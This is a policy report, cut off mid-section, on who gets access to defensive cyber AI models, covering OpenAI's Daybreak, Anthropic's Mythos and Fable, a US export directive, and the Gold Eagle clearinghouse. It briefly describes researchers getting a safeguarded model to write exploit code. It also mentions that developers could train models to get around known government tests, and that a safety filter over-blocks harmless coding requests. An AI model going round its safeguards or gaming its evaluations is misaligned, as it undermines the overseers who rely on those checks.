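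The business check should be easy, provided someone notices the email from Persona. If OpenAI approves the utility for Blue, the new permissions start switched off, and an administrator must turn them on for particular users or projects, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. The contractor could do this in an afternoon. But the August terms allow only the utility's "own personnel" to use the access, and forbid sharing credentials with third parties unless OpenAI consents in writing, so the contractor, who is the only person able to do the work, may need further permission.

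The application would most likely stall at the next step, when the utility has to name someone to run the first task and someone to review the results, though OpenAI would still count the utility as an approved organisation. The plant operators can tell whether a pump has switched on, but not whether a suspected flaw is real or a suggested fix is safe. The model would also have little to work on without the vendor's source code.

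The contractor could not solve this by joining in its own name, because ordinary members may not use Daybreak in services they sell. Selling such services requires a place in OpenAI's partner programme. Security firms had announced more than 35 products and services through that programme by September. A partner's service would be more useful to this utility than membership, if it could afford one.

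*Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026) describes a scheme from October that starts with practical help rather than a login. Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute are offering free security tools, training and installation to up to 500 American utilities. Any water, wastewater, electric or gas utility with annual revenue under $100 million is eligible, which the founders say covers 97% of utilities. The manager could check that rule against the accounts in a minute. However, the money works out at $20,000 per utility, and 500 places will cover only a small share of those eligible.

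### Refusal without reasons

An applicant that fails verification may get another attempt. OpenAI says that if the applicant still fails, support staff cannot override the decision, grant access or give details of the checks. Refused applicants get no explanation and cannot appeal. An organisation that thinks OpenAI has recorded its eligibility wrongly can ask its OpenAI account team to confirm whether it is eligible, which helps a bank with an account manager more than a utility that has never bought anything from OpenAI.

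There is a case for some secrecy, since an impostor who learns which check failed can prepare better for the next attempt, but that doesn't justify giving no explanation. OpenAI could tell a utility whether the problem was its identity, location or planned use without revealing how it tests any of them.

After a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts. It apologised and told the people affected to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee that they would regain access. Approved members have more recourse when the safeguards block a clearly defensive request, because they can send the details to support.

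### More members, but which ones?

The best argument for verification is scale. In September OpenAI reported thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, about ten times the membership of Glasswing, although a company with two workspaces may count twice. An operator that no developer has heard of can apply, and it can read the main criteria first, even though OpenAI doesn't publish how it weighs them. The developer also needs to know much less, because it can check that a utility exists without knowing how many hospitals depend on its water.

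More members also mean more accounts for an attacker to steal, which was Anthropic's reason for starting with a short list. OpenAI acknowledges on its application form that its checks will not prevent all misuse. The tiers are a reasonable response, because Blue adds little ability to build attacks and OpenAI is stricter with Red, which carries most of the danger.

Verification favours organisations that are good at applying. The kinds of member OpenAI named in September were cybersecurity companies, defence organisations and law enforcement. Earlier participants included US Bank and the security companies SpecterOps and Zscaler, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem*. When the scheme began, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* offered $10 million in credits to teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.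 That is a sensible way to get flaws fixed, but it excludes any operator that has never had a security team. OpenAI has not broken down the 2,000 by sector, so they could include many water utilities and hospitals or almost none.

It is also hard to tell what the members have achieved. OpenAI reports that after attacks on American water systems, water utilities used its help to develop patches and confirm fixes while the water kept running, but it gives no numbers. The most solid figures come from Patch the Planet, a related project in which the security firm Trail of Bits reviews what the models find in open-source software. By the start of November, OpenAI's *Daybreak* listed 1,885 findings in 65 projects, 661 patches, and 458 patches that maintainers had accepted. Accepted patches equal about 24% of findings, while roughly 4% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers were marked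 fixed. The two percentages measure slightly different things, and OpenAI's project is much smaller. Still, maintainers seem to fix a larger share of flaws when an expert has checked the finding and a tested patch comes with it. Applicants to Daybreak do not automatically get either.

Anthropic has since moved towards the same method with its Cyber Verification Program. As with OpenAI, a refused operator can still use the general models with their safeguards on. The main difference is that the US government has a say in who gets access to Anthropic's top tier, whereas under OpenAI's published procedure, OpenAI alone decides. A second reviewer might notice an important operator that the developer had missed, but might also reject one that the developer would have accepted.

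### Who goes first

Verification approves organisations but doesn't rank them. This doesn't matter while there is enough computing power for all of them. But suppose a serious flaw in a common industrial controller becomes public one morning, and 2,000 approved organisations each want ten hours of heavy use that day. If OpenAI can supply 5,000 hours, only 500 of them can get all ten. First come, first served would favour operators with staff on duty overnight, and charging more would favour banks. The approval factors that OpenAI lists wouldn't help it choose among them, because they don't include how many people would lose water or power if an operator failed.

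OpenAI has occasionally put infrastructure first. In the spring it offered a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure, before releasing the full version on 22 June. In September it committed $1 billion, with priority for water and wastewater systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, non-profits, open-source maintainers, and other organisations with few security resources. But OpenAI states no order among these groups, and the list is broad enough to include both a city's water supply and a volunteer software project. OpenAI promises neither funding nor a timeline in the form for requesting the money, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*.

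Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* reports that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants recipients to use within six months. That is about $5.5 million a day. Only organisations with engineers ready to run large scans can use credits that quickly, and a utility with no security staff may barely use any. If OpenAI judges the scheme by how much credit its members use, it will tend to favour better-staffed applicants. It could counter this by reserving a share for small operators and providing engineers to help them use it, but it would then have to decide which small operators come first, or ask someone who knows the sector to decide.

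## The US government's approved list for Mythos 5 and its trusted partners

Anthropic and OpenAI at first chose their recipients alone, but the US government soon became involved. Between April and August 2026, US officials opposed an expansion of Anthropic's list, issued an order that led the company to switch off its strongest model, and approved more than 100 named organisations to regain access to it. They also wrote a procedure for choosing who gets later models first, and did all this without new legislation.

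### The April objection

In late April Anthropic planned to add about 70 organisations to the roughly 50 that already had Mythos Preview, and the White House told the company it disagreed. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials feared misuse and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the work of government users such as the National Security Agency (NSA). The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says the White House adviser David Sacks was among those who thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors.

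Anthropic rejected the second ground. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* quotes a company spokesperson who said, "Compute is not a constraint," and added that Anthropic was talking to the government about bringing in more organisations. Outsiders cannot tell who was right without figures for Anthropic's capacity.

If the officials were right, they were asking for the government's share to come first. That has some merit, since the NSA can warn many operators about a flaw, while a power company mostly protects itself. But an official who wants the model for a government agency is badly placed to judge whether a hospital needs it more, because the agency and the hospital would be competing for the same computing time.

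The reports describe a disagreement and mention no legal order. Anthropic did not expand access until June, when it added roughly twice as many organisations as the White House had opposed adding. It is unclear whether officials had agreed by then.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5, the safeguarded version, to the public. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

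Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The company now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, which also took a defensive tool away from American operators.

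Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, but he did not explain what had made the risk urgent. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials offered only verbal evidence of a possible way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, which is something most operators would want it to do.

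The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, itself a Glasswing partner. They had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The administration said that Amazon had raised a real concern and that Anthropic had failed to take it seriously. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic and asked officials to lift the restrictions.

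The legal basis was also new. Lutnick relied on a 2018 export control law and on rules against diverting technology to foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had consistently held that a customer who uses software over the internet does not receive an export, because nobody transfers the software itself. The department took this view in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the department lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it went beyond the law.

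Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the directive before a House committee in July. He testified that other departments had not reviewed it and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). Applications for ordinary export licences go to the State, Defense and Energy departments. The Energy Department is also the sector risk management agency for electricity, so the faster procedure skipped a department that could have asked what a shutdown would do to power companies.

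The shutdown probably did little harm to Glasswing's members, because they seem to have kept the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic said on 12 June that the order would not affect its other models. This is not quite conclusive, because the company did not name Mythos Preview, and Lutnick's phrase "the Mythos or Fable models" could cover it. But if members did keep it, they lost only a model they had been able to use for at most three days.

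### More than 100 names in an annex

Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex to his letter, and to their foreign employees. The annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). That made the list about half as long as Glasswing's.

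| Period in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | A small number of Glasswing partners | The public |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | US organisations in the annex, as Anthropic restored their access | No customers |
| From 1 July | A set of US organisations, with wider access still under discussion | The public |

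Officials did not name the recipients. In a statement included in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), Anthropic called them "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers," which could describe a security company, a telephone network or a water utility.

The selection rule was no clearer. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners". Like OpenAI's verification, this evaluation tests whether an organisation is a safe recipient, not how badly it needs help. A utility missing from the annex could not tell whether officials distrusted it, thought it unimportant or had never considered it.

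Semafor reports that US officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. A government may well know things about such a company that Anthropic doesn't. Removing that one company would have been an ordinary use of intelligence, but the annex left out every foreign organisation. European officials were frustrated that their access depended on decisions in Washington.

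Even organisations on the list had no guarantee of keeping access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". A power company that planned three months of testing around Mythos 5 could therefore lose the model halfway through, with fixes written but not yet tested.

On 30 June the department lifted its controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to Mythos 5 to Glasswing's wider group of American and foreign partners, so officials still had a say in who was on the list after a licence was no longer legally required.

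In return, Anthropic promised designated agencies earlier access to new models, staff to help with their tests, and computing power for government research. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. This mainly affected people without Mythos 5, including any small operator using Fable to check its own scripts.

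### OpenAI's release, customer by customer

On the day Lutnick approved the annex, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. Two White House offices had asked it to limit the release while officials worked out how to test new models. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

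Accounts of the government's role differ. Quartz (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in a memo that access would begin with 20 partners and that the government was approving it "customer by customer". In public, OpenAI described the partners as a group "whose participation has been shared with the government". Approving each customer gives officials a veto, whereas a developer that only shares its list still makes the choice itself. A customer that officials turn down has no obvious way to find out who made the decision.

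OpenAI complied, but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The delay was therefore less than two weeks, which is reasonable if officials were looking for serious faults in the safeguards. It is harder to see why 20 partners was the right number for a general-purpose model, when Anthropic had started with about 50 for Mythos Preview.

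A dispute followed over whether this was a one-off. On 17 July CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would both need government approval for their partner lists in future. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites that report and quotes a White House official who denied that the government provides "approvals for AI releases" and called participation voluntary. Yet Lutnick had written in a post, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that officials worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

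Later practice bears CNBC out for the top tier of Anthropic's verification programme but not, on paper, for OpenAI's Daybreak.

### How the order defines a trusted partner

The June decisions were improvised, although an executive order already required a procedure for choosing partners. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, ten days before the directive. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up the procedure, which was to have three parts.

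1. Officials test a model's cyber capabilities with a classified set of benchmarks. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether the model passes a threshold that makes it a covered frontier model.
2. The developer may give the federal government access to that model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government work together to select those partners.

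Suppose a developer has a covered model ready on 1 March. The government could have it until 31 March, the trusted partners would get it next, and everyone else would wait for the general release. Anthropic estimated in June that the head start would be six to twelve months, so operators would lose a noticeable part of it if officials used the full period. Axios reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so the review may come when the model is otherwise ready to use.

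The government could also use its access for purposes other than testing. The order requires appropriate terms on confidentiality and use, but does not limit agencies to checking the model's safety. An agency could presumably spend the month looking for flaws in its own systems, which would give it a head start over every operator in the country.

The order gives very little guidance on choosing partners. Their early access is meant to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". That purpose would justify choosing a bank, a controller maker or a security company, but it does not help decide between them. The order sets out no way for an operator to apply or for the developer and the government to settle a disagreement. Section 2, which created a clearinghouse for software flaws, mentions rural hospitals and local utilities, but section 3 does not.

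The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work, and that choice of departments may skew the result. Including CISA is an improvement on April, when it had no access to Mythos. The Treasury knows the banks, but the departments that know power stations, hospitals and waterworks best are covered only by a general phrase about coordinating with other agencies "as appropriate". A group with no specialist in power or water could easily repeat the gaps in Anthropic's first list.

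The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects to a different concentration of power, in which the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. One argument for keeping the tests secret is that developers could train models to get around a known test, a possibility raised by Siméon Campos, an AI startup founder, in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). A second official with the right clearance could check the NSA's decisions without revealing the tests.

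All of this is voluntary on paper, and the order states that section 3 does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Kessler was franker in July. When a member of the House committee asked what would happen if the next developer did not come forward, he replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that saw Anthropic lose two models in an evening is unlikely to refuse.

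### A framework that few people have read

Officials finished the framework by the August deadline and then declined to publish it. The order classifies the tests and threshold, but not the framework. A White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about a White House briefing on 4 August. According to Axios, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Various officials carry out the review, rather than a single agency. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Axios could not establish which trusted partners would get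 early access, or whether foreign governments could qualify.

That missing information matters more to operators than the rest. A hospital needs to know whether hospitals can become trusted partners and whom to ask, but it doesn't need to know how the NSA scores a model. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America, and reports confusion about the programme outside the administration. Such demand and confusion give a company with a Washington office a large advantage over a town waterworks, even if no official intends this.

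Smaller AI developers worry that customers will prefer closed models with apparent government approval, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were at the briefing, but most small and open-source companies were not. Companies that publish their models' weights did not know whether they could submit a model. If the smaller developers are right about customers, operators may end up with fewer suppliers and higher prices.

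Leaving out open models may spare small developers some paperwork, but it does nothing about the models that attackers can download. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one benchmark. Sacks, by then a former White House official, called this concerning and warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules.

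People of differing politics objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who is sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, wanted a civilian agency in charge, where the public could see and question its work. In September more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports a lawsuit against federal agencies over the undisclosed rules. The White House had not released the rules by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

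### What officials know, and what they owe operators

The government has advantages over AI developers in deciding who gets access. Its intelligence agencies may know that foreign hackers are already inside a particular regional power company, which no developer's application form would reveal. Officials can also compare developers' lists. If Anthropic and OpenAI both help the same large banks and neither reaches the water utilities near a naval base, neither company could see that gap from its own list.

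It also has a public mandate, which has some value, as Kessler's hearing showed. Members of Congress from both parties questioned him in public about the June directive or his bureau's priorities, and he had to explain why no other department had reviewed the letter. Nobody at Anthropic had to answer similar questions about leaving out the water sector in April. However, the hearing came a month after the shutdown and dealt more with the directive than with the choice of names in the annex.

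There is little sign that officials used these advantages to rank operators. The concern about the South Korean company suggests that they used intelligence to exclude a recipient, which is useful, but vetting is only part of allocation. No one has published a count of fixes by the organisations in the annex. The list's clearest achievement was to restore those organisations' access to a model that a government order had taken from them two weeks earlier.

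Officials handled the June decisions poorly, even if there was an emergency. Anthropic had no time to separate American users from foreign ones. With two days' notice, it might have been able to keep Mythos 5 running for Glasswing members whose staff it could check. If the danger was too great to give that notice, officials could have written to the affected operators afterwards and explained as much as was safe to share.

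Some secrecy about the annex is reasonable, because thieves could use a public list to find organisations that hold a powerful hacking tool. But officials could publish the rule for choosing partners and the number from each sector without naming anyone. If the count showed 30 banks and no water utilities, for example, the water sector would know it had grounds to complain.

A utility left off the list would still need somewhere to take its complaint. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) shows that the only procedure in Lutnick's first letter was a licence application by Anthropic. The executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If the utility asked why it was missing, Anthropic could say that Commerce had approved the list, and Commerce could say that Anthropic chooses its own customers. In that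 respect, joint selection is worse than Glasswing's original arrangement, in which Anthropic was clearly responsible.

An outside reviewer would be especially useful here because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In March, the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This does not prove that the June directive was retaliation. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which is strongly critical of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But officials who had good reasons would also benefit from independent confirmation of them.

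The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts whenever an administration restricts a model. Those protections would mostly help developers, which have the lawyers to use them. A small utility left off a partner list would benefit more from written reasons within a few days and a second decision from someone who did not draw up the list.

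## Gold Eagle: a federal clearinghouse that shares findings

Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse that opened on 14 July 2026, collects security flaws that AI models have found, checks them and passes on the fixes. An operator that isn't on any partner list can install these fixes without receiving a model, passing a developer's checks or employing anyone who could run a model.

Section 2(d) of the June executive order called for the clearinghouse. The White House gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form it, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA, and in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators. It opened 12 days late. It was meant to prevent duplicate scanning, find and confirm flaws, decide which to fix first and coordinate patch distribution.

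### From a report to a patch

The launch statement from the White House (2026) lists the Treasury, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA. It also mentions open-source partners and critical infrastructure companies without naming any. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) lists Anthropic as an expected participant. A senior official told reporters that Gold Eagle would use closed models, including Mythos, to search for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

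Suppose a bank runs an AI model on an open-source library in its payment system and finds a flaw. The report goes into the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a Carnegie Mellon University platform that CISA uses to coordinate the disclosure of flaws. Gold Eagle's software merges duplicate reports and helps check whether the flaw is real. A team of government and industry engineers then decides how urgent it is and works on a fix, as an official explained in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The clearinghouse sends the confirmed flaw and its fix to software vendors, federal agencies and operators. In July its administrators were still building a way to share this information without leaks.

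Merging duplicate findings can spare software maintainers a lot of work. If 40 companies scan the same library with similar models, its maintainers could receive 40 reports of one flaw, and Project Glasswing showed how quickly maintainers become overloaded. The engineers could help even more, because they supply skilled work that access to a model does not. The number of engineers is not public.

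Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw, so a vendor may ignore a report and a utility may leave a patch uninstalled. The White House said at launch that the clearinghouse had begun to receive and rank flaws, but it gave no numbers, and no count of completed fixes has emerged since. In Geller (2026), *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, experts call the government's promises overblown but think the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

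### Ranking flaws means ranking operators

The order in which flaws are patched determines which operators get help first. Suppose the engineers can finish one fix a week and have two confirmed flaws. One is in a web program that 4,000 banks and insurers use, and could let an attacker read customer records. The other is in a pump controller at 60 water utilities that serve 9,000 people each, and could let an attacker stop the pumps.

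The team would put the banks and insurers first if it ranked flaws by the number of organisations affected, and the 540,000 people who drink the water first if it ranked them by physical danger. A week's delay hardly matters, but the utilities, though never turned down, would wait about seven months if 30 widely used business programs all came before the controller.

Neither the order nor the launch statement sets a rule for ranking. The closest thing is CISA's directive to civilian federal agencies, which encourages them to rank flaws by demonstrable risk and by how easily an attacker could exploit them, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). Those criteria work well for comparing two flaws on one agency's network, but to compare a bank with a waterworks, the team also needs to know how each system's failure would affect the public.

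The Treasury's leading role could lead the team to favour banks in its ranking. At the launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke mainly about protecting financial institutions. Consumer Finance Monitor takes his statement as a sign that the administration sees the financial sector as a likely main beneficiary. Banks need the help, but section 2(d), like the order's rules on trusted partners, names no department that specialises in power, water or health, so CISA must represent all three. If Gold Eagle published the number of fixes for each sector, outsiders could tell whether banks were being favoured. A water utility that thinks the team ranked its controller too low has no published way to challenge the decision.

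### The order's promise to small operators

Section 2(c)(iii) required CISA to issue directives or guidance by 2 July to ease access to cybersecurity tools for state and local authorities and for small operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The tools were to include covered frontier models "where appropriate". American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models* reported that community banks welcomed the provision.

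CISA has little public record of helping private operators get defensive AI. Its directive on ranking flaws covers federal agencies and generally does not apply to private operators. Its guidance on Gold Eagle deals with reporting flaws, which is little help to a hospital that has no means of finding them. There is no publicly known CISA program that gives such a hospital a frontier model. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* on a pilot for rural hospitals in South Carolina, but the national cyber director launched it, not CISA.

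Lack of capacity is probably part of the reason. Cybersecurity Dive described the order as a major test for a diminished CISA. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, says that CISA now sends out fewer alerts. He adds that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, now adds context to only some published flaws. He blames smaller staffs and budgets for both changes. An operator with nobody to judge a flaw depends heavily on such advice, and the number of flaws is rising.

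### What officials have settled since July

When Gold Eagle launched, officials had explained little about how it would work day to day, though some details were clearer by early September.

| Question | At launch in July | By early September |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it each day? | The Treasury led, but officials named no agency for daily operations | The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department shared management, and reports went through CISA's platform |
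| How does a company join? | No procedure | Companies could submit AI-found flaws, but the terms of participation were still unclear |
| How does it protect sensitive reports? | Officials had not said | Lawyers still advised companies to check which legal protections applied |
| How does it fit with existing programmes? | Unclear | It adds to CISA's disclosure programme and does not replace it |

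The most complete answer is about existing programmes, where CISA tells people to keep using VINCE for traditional disclosure and to report attacks in progress through the usual incident channels. Shared management is less reassuring, because each of the three departments can assume another is handling a complaint.

Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, argues in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that the sharing could be particularly valuable to small operators such as local governments and could "level the playing field". This benefit depends on whether the companies that can find flaws are willing to report them.

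### Why a bank might keep quiet

Two days after the launch, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reported a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that disclosing flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits.

For example, a bank might find a flaw in its own login software in March, report it, and need four months to replace the software. A supervisor could treat the report as proof that the bank had knowingly run unsafe software since March. If thieves used the flaw in May, lawyers for the bank's customers could make the same argument. A bank that had never looked for the flaw would have no such report to be used against it.

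The Treasury's role adds to the worry because the department includes the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. There is no sign that Gold Eagle passes reports to bank supervisors, but a careful bank would want a written promise that it won't. The electricity industry separates help from enforcement for much the same reason.

Staying out could also create problems for a bank. Consumer Finance Monitor suggests that supervisors may eventually see participation in Gold Eagle, or at least attention to its findings, as part of sound risk management. A bank might then have to justify its decision whether or not it took part.

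Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies may be especially hesitant to report a flaw that has no fix yet. A team of engineers would be most useful for those flaws. Barney wants stronger legal protection for companies that report voluntarily.

### A legal shield that expires on 11 December

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies from lawsuits for sharing signs of a cyber threat, or defences against one, with each other or with the federal government. It also protects them from antitrust claims, which matters when competing banks share this information. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* lists further safeguards on disclosure, legal privilege and regulators' use of the information. The American Public Power Association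 points out that the Act counts publicly owned power utilities as private entities, so they get these protections too.

It's less certain how far the Act would help the bank with the faulty login software. Its definition of a threat indicator includes security vulnerabilities, so the bank's report could qualify. But the Act's protection covers sharing information, so customers could still sue over the theft itself. A company that reports to the government also has to use a channel the Act recognises, and Congress wrote those rules more than a decade before Gold Eagle existed. Wiley Rein advises companies to consider whether their participation qualifies and, if unsure, to seek protection elsewhere, such as in a contract.

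As of early December 2026, the Act is due to expire in a few days. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and it lapsed until 12 November. It lapsed again for several days in early 2026, until a spending bill signed on 3 February revived it through 30 September, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that a stopgap bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December.

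The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to adopt the ten-year renewal. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to come with limits on government pressure over online speech. Democrats won the Senate in November, so he will lose the chair in January, but the Act is due to expire before then.

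A White House official said at the launch that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. The first lapse did much less damage than this warning suggests. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing* reports that Errol Weiss, security chief of Health-ISAC, the health sector's sharing centre, said the lapse had almost no effect on the rate of sharing. Daniel has not seen much change either, though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share.

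Still, established sharing groups can rely on habits and trust that Gold Eagle has not had time to build. Gold Eagle also needs companies to tell the government about flaws that are still open to attack, which is riskier than sharing the address of a hostile server. A lapse would probably harm Gold Eagle more than it harmed Health-ISAC.

### What happened to Automated Indicator Sharing

The government already pools security information through Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service now run by CISA. Participants' computers use it to exchange technical signs of attack, such as the internet address of a server that spreads malicious software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Expired US Cyber Law Puts Data Sharing and Threat Response at Risk* explains that the 2015 Act shielded businesses from lawsuits when they shared data this way. AIS therefore had a clearer legal footing than Gold Eagle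 has now.

Even so, the number of indicators shared through AIS fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and the number of participants fell too, according to a 2024 report by the Homeland Security inspector general. Indicators fell partly because an important federal contributor stopped sharing over security concerns, so the 93% drop does not mean that companies left in the same proportion.

Gold Eagle could come to depend on a few contributors in the same way. If one AI developer supplied most of the confirmed flaws and then fell out with the administration, as Anthropic has done before, small operators would lose much of the benefit. The inspector general also found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supplied data to AIS. Gold Eagle needs such a strategy even more because it is asking companies for more sensitive information.

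## Banking: FS-ISAC and its largest members

Gold Eagle depends on companies trusting a body that opened in July. Banks have had their own body since 1999, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a member-funded non-profit. People often cite it as the model for other sectors. FS-ISAC shares warnings, not AI models, but it already decides which members get which services, so its record gives some idea of how an industry body would ration defensive AI.

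### Who runs it and who pays

According to FS-ISAC's *Who we are*, members elect the board from among themselves, and the board sets the strategy. Large firms are prominent on the board. *Bank of America’s Kris Fador elected FS-ISAC board chair* reports that Fador, Bank of America's security chief, succeeded a Citi executive. New directors joined at the same time from the banks PNC and Truist, the exchange operator CME and the payment network Swift. These are only some of the directors, so they don't show whether large firms hold a majority.

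FS-ISAC sets annual dues according to a firm's exposure to cyber risk, which it judges by criteria such as assets, revenue and clearing customers. It uses similar measures of size to assign each member a tier. Higher tiers get more logins to the alert platform, from one to unlimited, and the tiers also differ in several other services.

| Logins to the alert platform | Automated data feed | Monthly meeting of security chiefs | Regional committee that sets the threat level |
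|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, 100, 75 or 50 | Included | Yes | Open to members |
| 25 | Extra fee | No | Open to members |
| 10 or 4 | Extra fee | No | Not offered |
| 3 or 1 | Not offered | No | Not offered |

Members in every tier get notices of critical vulnerabilities and unlimited use of a secure chat service. US community institutions and credit unions with assets under $1 billion can instead choose to receive only the intelligence that FS-ISAC classes as critical to the whole sector, without using the members' platforms.

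Tiers based on size would be a poor way to ration defensive AI. They make sense for logins, because a bank with 200 security analysts needs more logins than a bank with one. But they already misallocate the automated feed, which FS-ISAC includes for the banks with the most people to read alerts and withholds from those with the fewest.

### How a warning travels

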